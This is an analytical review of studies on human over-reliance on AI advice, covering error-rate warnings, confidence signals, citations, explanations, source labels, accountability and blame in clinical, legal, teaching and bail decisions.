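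A simpler approach is to tell people how often an AI is wrong, without identifying which answers are wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with students and other lay people. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether an image of tissue had more dark or more light cells. An AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60/40 mix of colours.

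In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure.

| Information about the AI | Errors on images with wrong advice |
|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% |
| "80% correct" | 20% |
| No figure | 29% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the error rate is better than emphasising the accuracy rate. The evidence for this is weak, because the "80% correct" group didn't differ significantly from either the "20% wrong" group or the group given no figure. Only the latter two groups differed significantly from each other, and only in the second half of the images with wrong advice.

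The students who heard about the error rate got better at rejecting the AI's wrong advice, and they didn't make more mistakes when it was right. But the task was easy, because anyone who looked carefully at the image could usually see the answer. A patient who has no way to judge the advice can't use a warning to tell which advice is wrong.

A general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased had mixed results. In the second experiment, people who saw it made errors on about 17% of the images with wrong advice, compared with 30% of people who didn't. In the third, the figures were 32% and 35%, which wasn't a significant difference. People who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of the same images, so the error rate with the warning was still about eight times as high as with no advice.

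The warning may have helped later in the third experiment, after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had seen the warning then misclassified 15% of images of the same type, while those who had not seen it misclassified 24%. This difference wasn't significant either, but only the group without the warning did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI's help.

People may follow wrong advice because they can't tell which advice is wrong, rather than because they don't know how often the AI is wrong. After the first experiment, the students who had received no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true rate of 17% than that of either group given a figure, yet they followed the most wrong advice.

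### Confidence signals for clinicians

Doctors have more knowledge to help them act on a signal of uncertainty. Clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* said it was important for a diagnostic LLM to indicate when its answer was uncertain.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians involved in breast cancer care, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw an AI's diagnosis, and later saw its probabilities as well. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, they took longer, trusted the AI slightly less and agreed with it slightly less (by 0.19 points on a scale that went up to five) than when they saw no probability. A probability of 90% or more made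 no significant difference to trust or agreement, although the researchers write in their abstract that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

They also conclude that high confidence caused over-reliance and reduced accuracy, but their printed figures are hard to accept. They report a significant 1.5 percentage point drop in accuracy with high confidence (p = 0.020) and a non-significant 8.7 point drop with low confidence (p = 0.675). It would be odd for only the much smaller drop to be significant, so the two p-values may be swapped.

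In Rezaeian and colleagues' study, the clinicians may have done worse when the AI's confidence was low. Harder images could explain both this and why they took longer. The researchers didn't assign the confidence levels at random, and every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing a low confidence figure from the effects of image difficulty or practice.

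Qazi and colleagues followed their 2025 trial with a stronger test, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without confidence information. As in the earlier trial, the physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and it contained planted errors in three of the six cases.

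The confidence information included ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registry record, the rating was the average from three LLMs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave a rating of 100%.

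The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). We can't tell which part helped, because the same physicians saw both. The general accuracy figure might have made them more careful with every case, or the lights might have shown them which cases needed care. To separate these effects, a trial would need two more groups, one with only the accuracy figure and one with only the lights. This matters because a hospital can easily display one accuracy figure, while the lights require three LLMs to rate every recommendation.

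The lights may also work better on the errors that the researchers planted in the advice than on real ones. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, hadn't made the planted errors. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, that rater is the same LLM and may well make the mistake again.

The overall score also doesn't show whether the physicians got better at telling good advice from bad or just relied on ChatGPT less. Because ChatGPT's advice contained errors in half of the cases, relying on it less could have been enough to raise their scores. If, for example, the confidence information raised scores by 20 points in the cases with errors and lowered them by 5 points in the cases with sound advice, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. In a clinic where one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the same effects would lower the average score by nearly 4 points.

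## What citations, explanations and source labels do to reliance

A confidence signal helps only if the software can predict when it is likely to be wrong. Citations, explanations and labels that name an author can help even without such predictions, because they give professionals material for judging the advice themselves, but professionals may not use it.

### Three functions of a citation

A citation in an AI-generated memo can lead a lawyer to the passage that supports a claim, so that she can check it. It can also signal that someone else has already checked the claim, as a footnote in a respected textbook does, or it can merely make the text look authoritative.

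It is often reasonable to trust a textbook's footnote without reading the case, because the author has presumably read it and would be embarrassed if it didn't exist. An LLM's citation doesn't come with that assurance. Some tools retrieve documents before writing but then misstate them, and others write the answer first and then look for matching pages. Some of the lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings may have assumed that a citation meant somebody had found the case.

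Citations also vary in how easy they are to check. A link to a 60-page judgment and a link to one paragraph of it both lead to the right source, but a busy lawyer is much more likely to read the paragraph.

### Random citations that raised trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. The researchers recruited 303 lay people online, who each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. The citations were either the top results of a web search for the answer's text or random ones from earlier participants' questions.

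Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but that five citations raised trust no more than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. An unrelated web page can't support a claim, so the random citations must have raised trust by looking authoritative or by suggesting that someone had checked the answer.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). An answer counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over a citation number to reveal a web address, whether or not they opened the page. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to look at its source. When participants checked random citations, their trust ratings for those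 answers averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73).

These results are less certain than they look because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them. Ding and colleagues measured trust but not whether people acted on the answers or whether the answers were right.

People check sources more when they have something to decide. Villavicencio's participants, who had to answer medical questions, opened links much more often than Ding's, who could ask about anything they liked and didn't have to act on the answer.

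When few people check citations, adding them can do as much harm as good. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers, and without citations its users accept 12 of them (60%). With citations, they check two of the 20 and reject both, leaving 18 unchecked. If the citations also raise the acceptance rate for unchecked wrong answers from 60% to two-thirds, users again accept 12. With any larger increase, they accept more wrong answers than they would without citations.

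Citations can also reduce over-reliance. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which verifiable sources made people less likely to follow an LLM when it was wrong and supported appropriate reliance when it was right. The practical question is how to get people to use the sources.

### Lower trust but the same amount of editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail to make LLM answers easier to check. The system splits an answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists points from the papers that the answer leaves out.

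In a test of PaperTrail, 26 NASA scientists and engineers each edited two LLM drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to passages in the papers. The participants were experienced professionals but didn't know the papers involved.

| Average result | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
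| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. Participants trusted the LLM less after seeing its claims beside the evidence, but they kept about as much of its text.

Lack of time seems to have been part of the reason. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft, the system responded slowly, and more than half of the participants mentioned time constraints. One said these had made them depend on the AI more and check it less. Another didn't read any of the papers and thought the AI was "close enough to complete the task at hand".

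However, the similarity score measures how much wording people changed, not how many errors they left in. Correcting one wrong number in a 300-word draft would leave the score above 0.99, while rewriting half the sentences for style would lower it a lot without correcting any errors. A researcher who used PaperTrail to confirm a claim also had no reason to edit it. So lower trust didn't lead to more rewriting, but PaperTrail may still have helped people catch errors.

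### Why people don't check when they can

People may reasonably skip a check that takes more time than it is likely to save. Suppose a false claim in a brief would cause a lawyer ten hours of extra work. A two-minute check is worth making if the chance of an error is above one in 300, and a ten-minute check if it is above one in 60. A missed error may have no consequences for a participant in an experiment, so even a very quick check may not seem worthwhile.

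This could explain why trust can fall without any change in behaviour. If someone becomes more suspicious of an LLM and raises her estimate of the chance of an error from one in 500 to one in 350, she still won't make the two-minute check. She might make it if the software cut the time to 30 seconds, because the check would then be worth making whenever the chance of an error was above one in 1,200.

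The calculation also shows why laboratory results may mislead, since a lawyer who risks sanctions has much more reason to check than a NASA engineer editing a practice text. But a mistake also harms the lawyer's client, who may lose the case, so she will check too little if she considers only her own ten hours.

### Explanations

An explanation describes why the software gave its advice. A risk tool might show that two missed court dates raised a defendant's score and that his age lowered it. An image classifier might produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced its answer.

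Software can explain a wrong recommendation as easily as a right one. An explanation helps the user catch an error only if it includes something she can check against other evidence. Suppose a tool explains a defendant's risk score by listing two missed court dates, and the court file shows that one of them belongs to another man with the same name. The judge can then see that the score is too high. If the tool shows only that it gave great weight to age, she has no obvious way to tell whether that was right.

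In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, including professionals, students and online workers. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often don't improve decisions or reduce automation bias.

In an experiment with 92 radiologists reading mammograms, heatmaps made them more accurate when the AI was right but tended to lead to over-diagnosis when it was wrong, perhaps because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. The overall differences between the groups weren't significant. In another experiment, with radiologists and cardiologists, explanations increased trust in the AI without improving diagnoses. In a third, offering several kinds of explanation to people screening chemotherapy prescriptions didn't make them significantly better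 at spotting wrong recommendations.

Making explanations more or less detailed doesn't reliably prevent overreliance. Romeo and Conti cite a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, in which explanations with little information were particularly misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of personnel selection, complex explanations overloaded people.

The main exception they discuss is an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 participants solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions, and the researchers argue that people value an easy explanation more when the task is hard. Explanations suit mazes well because following a drawn route is much easier than finding one. A diagnosis is rarely so easy to check, but a legal claim sometimes is, if the explanation quotes and links to the exact sentence the claim depends on.

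### An experiment in which explanations had competing effects

Explanations might help people spot an AI's errors, but they might also make the AI look more competent. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 200 lay people, who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers compared participants' first and final answers to see when they switched to the AI's. About half the participants also saw a chart of how much each feature of the car affected the AI's estimate. The researchers tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

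On average, participants replaced one right answer with a wrong one from the AI and corrected 0.6 wrong answers, so the advice left them with about 0.4 fewer right answers out of twelve.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the decisions. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how perceived transparency was related to participants giving up right answers.

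| Link between perceived transparency and giving up right answers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

People who found the AI more transparent tended to give up more right answers overall. They also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with giving up more right answers. Among people with the same trust in the AI and the same view of its responsibility, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers.

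The experiment gives only weak evidence that explanations cause over-reliance. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not how transparent, competent or responsible the AI seemed to each person. Someone who had just abandoned three answers for the AI's might call it competent to justify switching. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people.

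Matschak and colleagues found that perceived transparency had almost the same total association with helpful switches (0.174) as with harmful ones (0.173). They emphasise that the links through trust and responsibility were significant only for harmful switches, but a simpler reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

### Telling people that the AI is biased

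An explanation can also warn people about a system's faults. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people in the US to grant or deny parole to candidates with profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers.

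Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, but the difference wasn't significant. Their accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. This isn't very surprising, since the chart described the AI's bias in general and couldn't show whether it was wrong about a particular candidate. A judge who learns that a tool is too harsh on Black defendants has reason to check its recommendations to detain them more carefully, but she still has to work out which ones are mistaken.

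Daish and colleagues also conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for African-American and Caucasian candidates was 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts. However, participants decided more cases in each successive condition, and gaps due to luck shrink as the number of cases grows. An unbiased participant who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Luck alone could therefore account for a decline of roughly this size, although the researchers judged from a simulation run beforehand that the unequal numbers of cases wouldn't distort their results.

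### Teachers and harsh marks from an AI

A source label can attribute advice to a person, an AI, or a person working with an AI. The label may affect how critically people examine the advice, even though it provides no evidence for it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this effect with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a recommended mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. The recommendation was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

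| Recommendation | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from an AI. With the AI label, their corrected marks were 0.30 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark, after adjusting for differences between teachers. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

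The evidence against the recommended mark was listed on the same page, so teachers didn't need to search for it. If they read the list and still left the mark too low because it came from an AI, that would be strong automation bias. But some may not have read the list, and the researchers didn't record who did.

Most of the error occurred regardless of the label. When teachers were told that a colleague had given the harsh mark, they ended up 1.4 points from a fair mark that they could work out from the list, and the AI label added only 0.3 points. This supports the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that wrong advice misleads people whatever its source, but it also shows that the source can increase the error somewhat. There was no group without a recommendation, so some of the 1.4 points may reflect how these teachers would have marked without one.

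It is unclear why only harsh marks produced a difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent and responsible. This explanation fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been partly justifying that choice.

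The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or considered themselves good with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but they provide no evidence that people comfortable with technology are better at catching its mistakes.

Judges may not defer to harsh algorithms in the same way. The judge in Dane County overrode harsh recommendations far more often than lenient ones. A teacher also has much less at stake in one exercise than a defendant does in a bail hearing.

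Professionals can also rate AI advice poorly and still follow it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated advice on chest X-rays lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

### Lay people and unlabelled legal advice

LLM advice can be persuasive even when people don't know its source. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave lay people in the UK answers to legal questions about traffic, planning and property, some written by a lawyer and some by an LLM. In the first experiment, participants who weren't told the source said they were more willing to act on the LLM's advice than on the lawyer's. The result was the same in a second experiment with 78 people.

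The preference must have come from the text itself, because there was no label. Schneiders and colleagues discuss the complexity of the language as a possible reason. Citations may not have distinguished the two sources very well. In the example they print, about a neighbour who seems about to demolish a house without permission, the lawyer and the LLM each cite a section of the same planning act. A lay reader sees an official-looking reference in both answers and may not know which section is relevant.

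In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the LLM's advice from the lawyer's more often than chance. The preference for the LLM's advice was measured in a separate experiment, so the people who preferred it may not have realised that it came from an LLM. Willingness to act on advice is also over-reliance only if the advice is wrong, and a clearer answer may sometimes deserve the preference.

Labelling an answer as AI-written can instead lower trust in it. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people without medical backgrounds rated health answers. They trusted answers labelled as human-written slightly more than those labelled as AI-written (3.80 against 3.67 out of 5). But whatever the label, they trusted answers actually written by an LLM more than those written by human professionals (3.85 against 3.62).

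Participants also looked more at the answer when it was labelled as coming from AI, and more at the label itself when it was labelled as coming from a human. A label that makes people read more carefully could reduce over-reliance without any change in the advice. But Sun and colleagues measured trust and attention, not whether participants noticed errors. Someone who doesn't know the right dose also won't spot a wrong one just by reading carefully.

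## Whether professionals check more when they must answer for the decision

People often don't check AI advice, even when checking is fairly easy. One proposed remedy is to make clear that a particular professional will have to answer for the decision. She would then face worse consequences for missing an error, so checking should seem more worthwhile. But she may expect others to blame her if she wrongly overrules the advice, and to blame the software if she follows it and turns out to be wrong. In that case, having to answer for the decision gives her a reason to follow the advice.

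### Responsibility and accountability

A radiologist is responsible for a report she signs, and a notice on her screen saying that the decision is hers only reminds her of that duty. She is accountable if she expects someone to ask for her reasons and expects consequences if they are poor. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, similarly defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a preparedness to account for one's actions.

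A hospital can put up the notice without changing anything else. If the radiologist knows that nobody will review her reports, she may reasonably ignore the notice.

Expecting to justify a decision doesn't always improve it. Hall's (2015) review of accountability research opens by quoting Adam Smith, who wrote that an accountable being must regulate its actions "according to the good-liking" of whoever it answers to. A doctor who expects questions might study the case more carefully, or just choose what she thinks the questioner will approve of.

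Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience. They then can't simply tell the audience what it wants to hear. Wilkins points out that these conditions are rare in real work, where people answer to managers or voters they know. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who must report a decision may consider how much their audience will value an algorithm's advice. Doctors may likewise find it easier to defend agreeing with an AI system if their hospital's management has just bought it and is proud of it.

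### Experiments with pilots and students

The best-known evidence that accountability reduces automation bias comes from a flight simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), people made responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid's recommendations more and showed less automation bias. Wilkins reports that both omission and commission errors fell.

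Whether accountability makes professionals check more probably depends on what they must answer for. A doctor whose hospital judges her by how many patients she sees per hour is accountable too, but she has a reason to check less.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students do a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Only the students who weren't accountable made more errors with the 60% aid than with the 80% aid.

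The results with professional pilots are less encouraging. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance, though pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. An earlier paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. But careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so these correlations don't show that making a careless pilot feel accountable would help. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demand for accountability may add little.

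Telling people they have a duty to check seems less effective than explaining what goes wrong when they don't. In the follow-up in which Skitka added "Verify" to the aid's directives, the students also received one of three kinds of training, and the aid gave six wrong directives.

| Training | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| "You can verify the aid's directives" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify the aid's directives" | 3.31 |
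| The same duty, plus an explanation of automation bias and its two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the first, but its members still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives, and the training didn't reduce omission errors. Students who worked in pairs, with both responsible for monitoring the instruments, made as many errors as students who worked alone. A second person can catch mistakes, but each person may also leave the checking to the other.

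Evidence from outside automation is also mixed. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability had no significant effect on people's moral judgements, whether they had to answer for their reasoning or for the outcome. It also discusses a meta-analysis in which the effect of accountability on performance ratings depended partly on whether raters answered to a superior or to the person they were rating.

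### A reminder of responsibility in personnel selection

Kupfer and colleagues tested a reminder much like one an employer might show on screen. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played personnel managers using a dashboard supposedly filled in by an AI. In each of two tasks, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it hadn't recognised. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

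One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third read that the dashboard only supported the decision, that European data protection law required participants to verify its assessments, and that they were responsible for the choice. This third group also expected to answer questions about its reasoning afterwards, so its instructions combined a reminder of responsibility with some accountability.

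| Average result | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right choices out of 5, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right choices out of 5, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The reminder led participants to report feeling more responsible, but it made no significant difference to how much they checked or how well they chose. The warning about errors led people to open significantly more pages but didn't significantly improve their choices either, perhaps because the task was fairly easy, with every group averaging more than four right choices out of five.

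The ratings are limited evidence that the third group felt more responsible. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because the data protection law made them feel responsible. Only the third group's instructions had mentioned that law, so its members may have agreed more because they recognised the reference. They also agreed more that they had checked for this reason, although the computer's log shows no clear increase in checking.

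Still, the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. The confidence interval for the reminder's effect runs from 3.9 fewer detailed pages opened to 8.2 more, and the upper end would be roughly twice as many as the group with basic instructions opened.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the reminder may have failed because the comparison group felt accountable too, since participants in any experiment expect researchers to evaluate them. This is more convincing than another of their explanations, that people do better when they are responsible for the decision process than when they are responsible for its outcome. The reminder did concern the process, because it told participants to verify the assessments and to expect questions about their reasoning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also got good results by making people responsible for performance and accuracy, which concern the outcome.

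The researchers also varied how much detail the dashboard's overview gave. Some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single percentage spent less time on the overview, but they didn't check the individual pages significantly less or make significantly worse choices.

### Bail recommendations as cover

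A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Court officers there could already tell judges by phone whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same.

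Following the recommendation required a large change in judges' decisions. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had released only 32% of them without money bail. Judges could still override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The risk scale ran from 0 to 24 points, with "high" starting at 14. Judges didn't see the points, so Albright could compare defendants just below and just above the cut-off, whose risks were similar. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Part of this gap arose because defendants just above the cut-off also had a "high" label and more often had a felony record. These differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, which leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40%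 over the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who avoided money bail.

However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have been hearing for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The low-risk label raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30–40%. This range is less certain than it looks because it treats the estimates as exact, even though the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 isn't statistically significant and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

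A second test avoids the problem by using defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so judges had little need for an algorithm to tell that they were low-risk. Before the law, 66% of them avoided money bail. Afterwards, the share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

Albright argues that the recommendation worked by changing who would get the blame. Judges have a reason to be too strict, because everyone can see the mistake when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody can see it when they jail someone who would have behaved well. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Albright also cites reports that New York judges, during a bail reform there, routinely said in court that they were releasing people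 only because the law forced them to.

Other explanations are possible. Albright's test assumes that the recommendation conveyed nothing beyond the risk level, but some judges may have learned something more from it. A judge can't tell from the word "moderate" whether a defendant has a 10% or a 40% chance of misbehaving, and a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants suggests that the legislature considers the risk acceptable. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy, or because giving a reason for an override was a small nuisance. The law, about 150 pages long, also made other changes, although Albright excluded the cases in which it directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest.

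No one measured how much blame the judges expected. The survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers preferred risk tools for their own protection makes Albright's explanation more plausible. But Kentucky's recommendation came from a legislature, and a software company's recommendation may protect a judge from blame much less.

If judges had been jailing too many people out of fear of blame, the recommendation may have improved their decisions by leading them to release more. The study shows that judges relied on the recommendation, but it doesn't show that they relied on it too much.

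### How blame changes the choice

A simple model shows how much difference cover could make. Suppose that a professional can either follow the advice or do the opposite, and that she cares only about blame. An error costs her F if she followed the advice and D if she departed from it. If she thinks the advice is wrong with probability q, following it has an expected cost of q × F. Departing from it is a mistake whenever the advice is right, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × D. She follows the advice when

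q × F < (1 − q) × D, which is the same as q < D / (F + D).

If both errors bring equal blame, the threshold is 50%, so she follows the advice whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If wrongly departing from the advice brings three times as much blame as wrongly following it (D = 3F), the threshold rises to 75%.

Suppose a doctor faces 100 cases in which she correctly thinks the advice has a 60% chance of being wrong. If she always follows it, she makes 60 errors and receives 60F of blame. If she always departs from it, she makes only 40 errors, but each brings three times the blame, for a total of 120F. Following the advice therefore halves her blame, although she makes 50% more errors. If she followed it for that reason, she would be acting against her own reading of the evidence, as in strong automation bias, but without trusting the software at all.

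Kentucky is slightly different because the recommendation was lenient. Suppose a judge would get nine times as much blame for releasing someone who then misbehaves as for jailing someone who wouldn't have, since hardly anyone notices the second error. She then releases only defendants with less than a 10% chance of misbehaving. If the recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, the threshold rises to about 18%, and she also releases everyone between 10% and 18%, even if she has learned nothing new about any defendant.

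The model predicts less well how judges respond to recommendations to set cash bail. It predicts that judges will nearly always follow them, because errors from following them are almost invisible while errors from rejecting them can end up in the news. Albright describes calls to remove a Milwaukee district attorney after a defendant on low bail killed someone, which were made partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. Yet the judge in Dane County rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, so judges evidently care about more than avoiding blame.

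Suppose the professional also counts any error as a loss of C because she wants to get the case right. The threshold becomes (D + C) / (F + D + 2C). With F = 1 and D = 3, it is 75% if C is 0 and 58% if C is 4. The more she cares about being right, the closer the threshold gets to 50% and the less the difference in blame affects her decision.

So far, the model covers only what she does once she has an opinion about the advice, but most commission errors in simulators seem to come from people not checking at all. If she would otherwise follow the advice, and a check reliably reveals errors, she should check when q × F is greater than the time the check takes, whatever the value of D. The lawyer who stood to lose ten hours over a false claim should make a ten-minute check if the chance of an error is above one in 60. If the court and her client partly excuse her because the AI was wrong, so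 that she stands to lose only five hours, the check is worth her time only if the chance is above one in 30.

### When visible responsibility helps and when it backfires

Naming the person who answers for a decision should reduce automation bias if it makes her expect questions about errors she made by following the advice. F then rises, which makes checking more worthwhile. If D rises by as much as F, she chooses as if she cared more about being right, and the threshold moves towards 50%.

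Having to answer for the decision should increase automation bias if the doctor is questioned only when she departs from the advice. For example, a hospital might require doctors to justify overrides in writing but not acceptances, which raises D and leaves F unchanged. If D rises from three times F to nine times F, the doctor follows the advice until she is 90% sure it's wrong. Public blame could have the same effect, and some experiments with mock jurors suggest that departing from AI advice draws extra blame. In that case, putting the doctor's name on the decision wouldn't help, because it would only remind her that overriding the advice is riskier for her.

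For accountability to increase checking, professionals must also expect questions before they decide, while they still have time to look at the evidence, and have enough skill to judge it. A reviewer with a few seconds per case can't check more, however accountable she feels, and neither can a nurse who has no way to diagnose the patient herself. Greater accountability would give both of them more reason to worry about errors, and probably more reason to use the software's advice to protect themselves from blame.

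Blame for following advice can also be too heavy. If F is nine times D, the threshold falls to 10%, and a doctor would reject advice that she thinks has a 15% chance of being wrong. Over 100 such cases with two options each, she would make 85 errors by rejecting the advice, compared with 15 by following it.

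## How jurors, patients and the public judge decisions made with AI

To find out whether people blame a doctor less when she has followed AI advice, researchers describe cases in which a patient was harmed and ask them whether the doctor was at fault.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a malpractice suit against a radiologist, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. Different participants read different things about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

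| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of scans cleared by the AI that do contain an abnormality.

The radiologist missed the bleed in every condition. Participants blamed the radiologist much more when the AI had found it, and only a little less, if at all, when the AI had missed it too. Participants were split between five conditions, so a six-point difference could easily be chance.

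Some extra blame is reasonable, because a warning gives a radiologist more reason to look carefully. How much more depends on how many of the warnings are false. If most are, as with the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts, a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be correct. Jurors never hear about these correct dismissals, because nobody sues over them.

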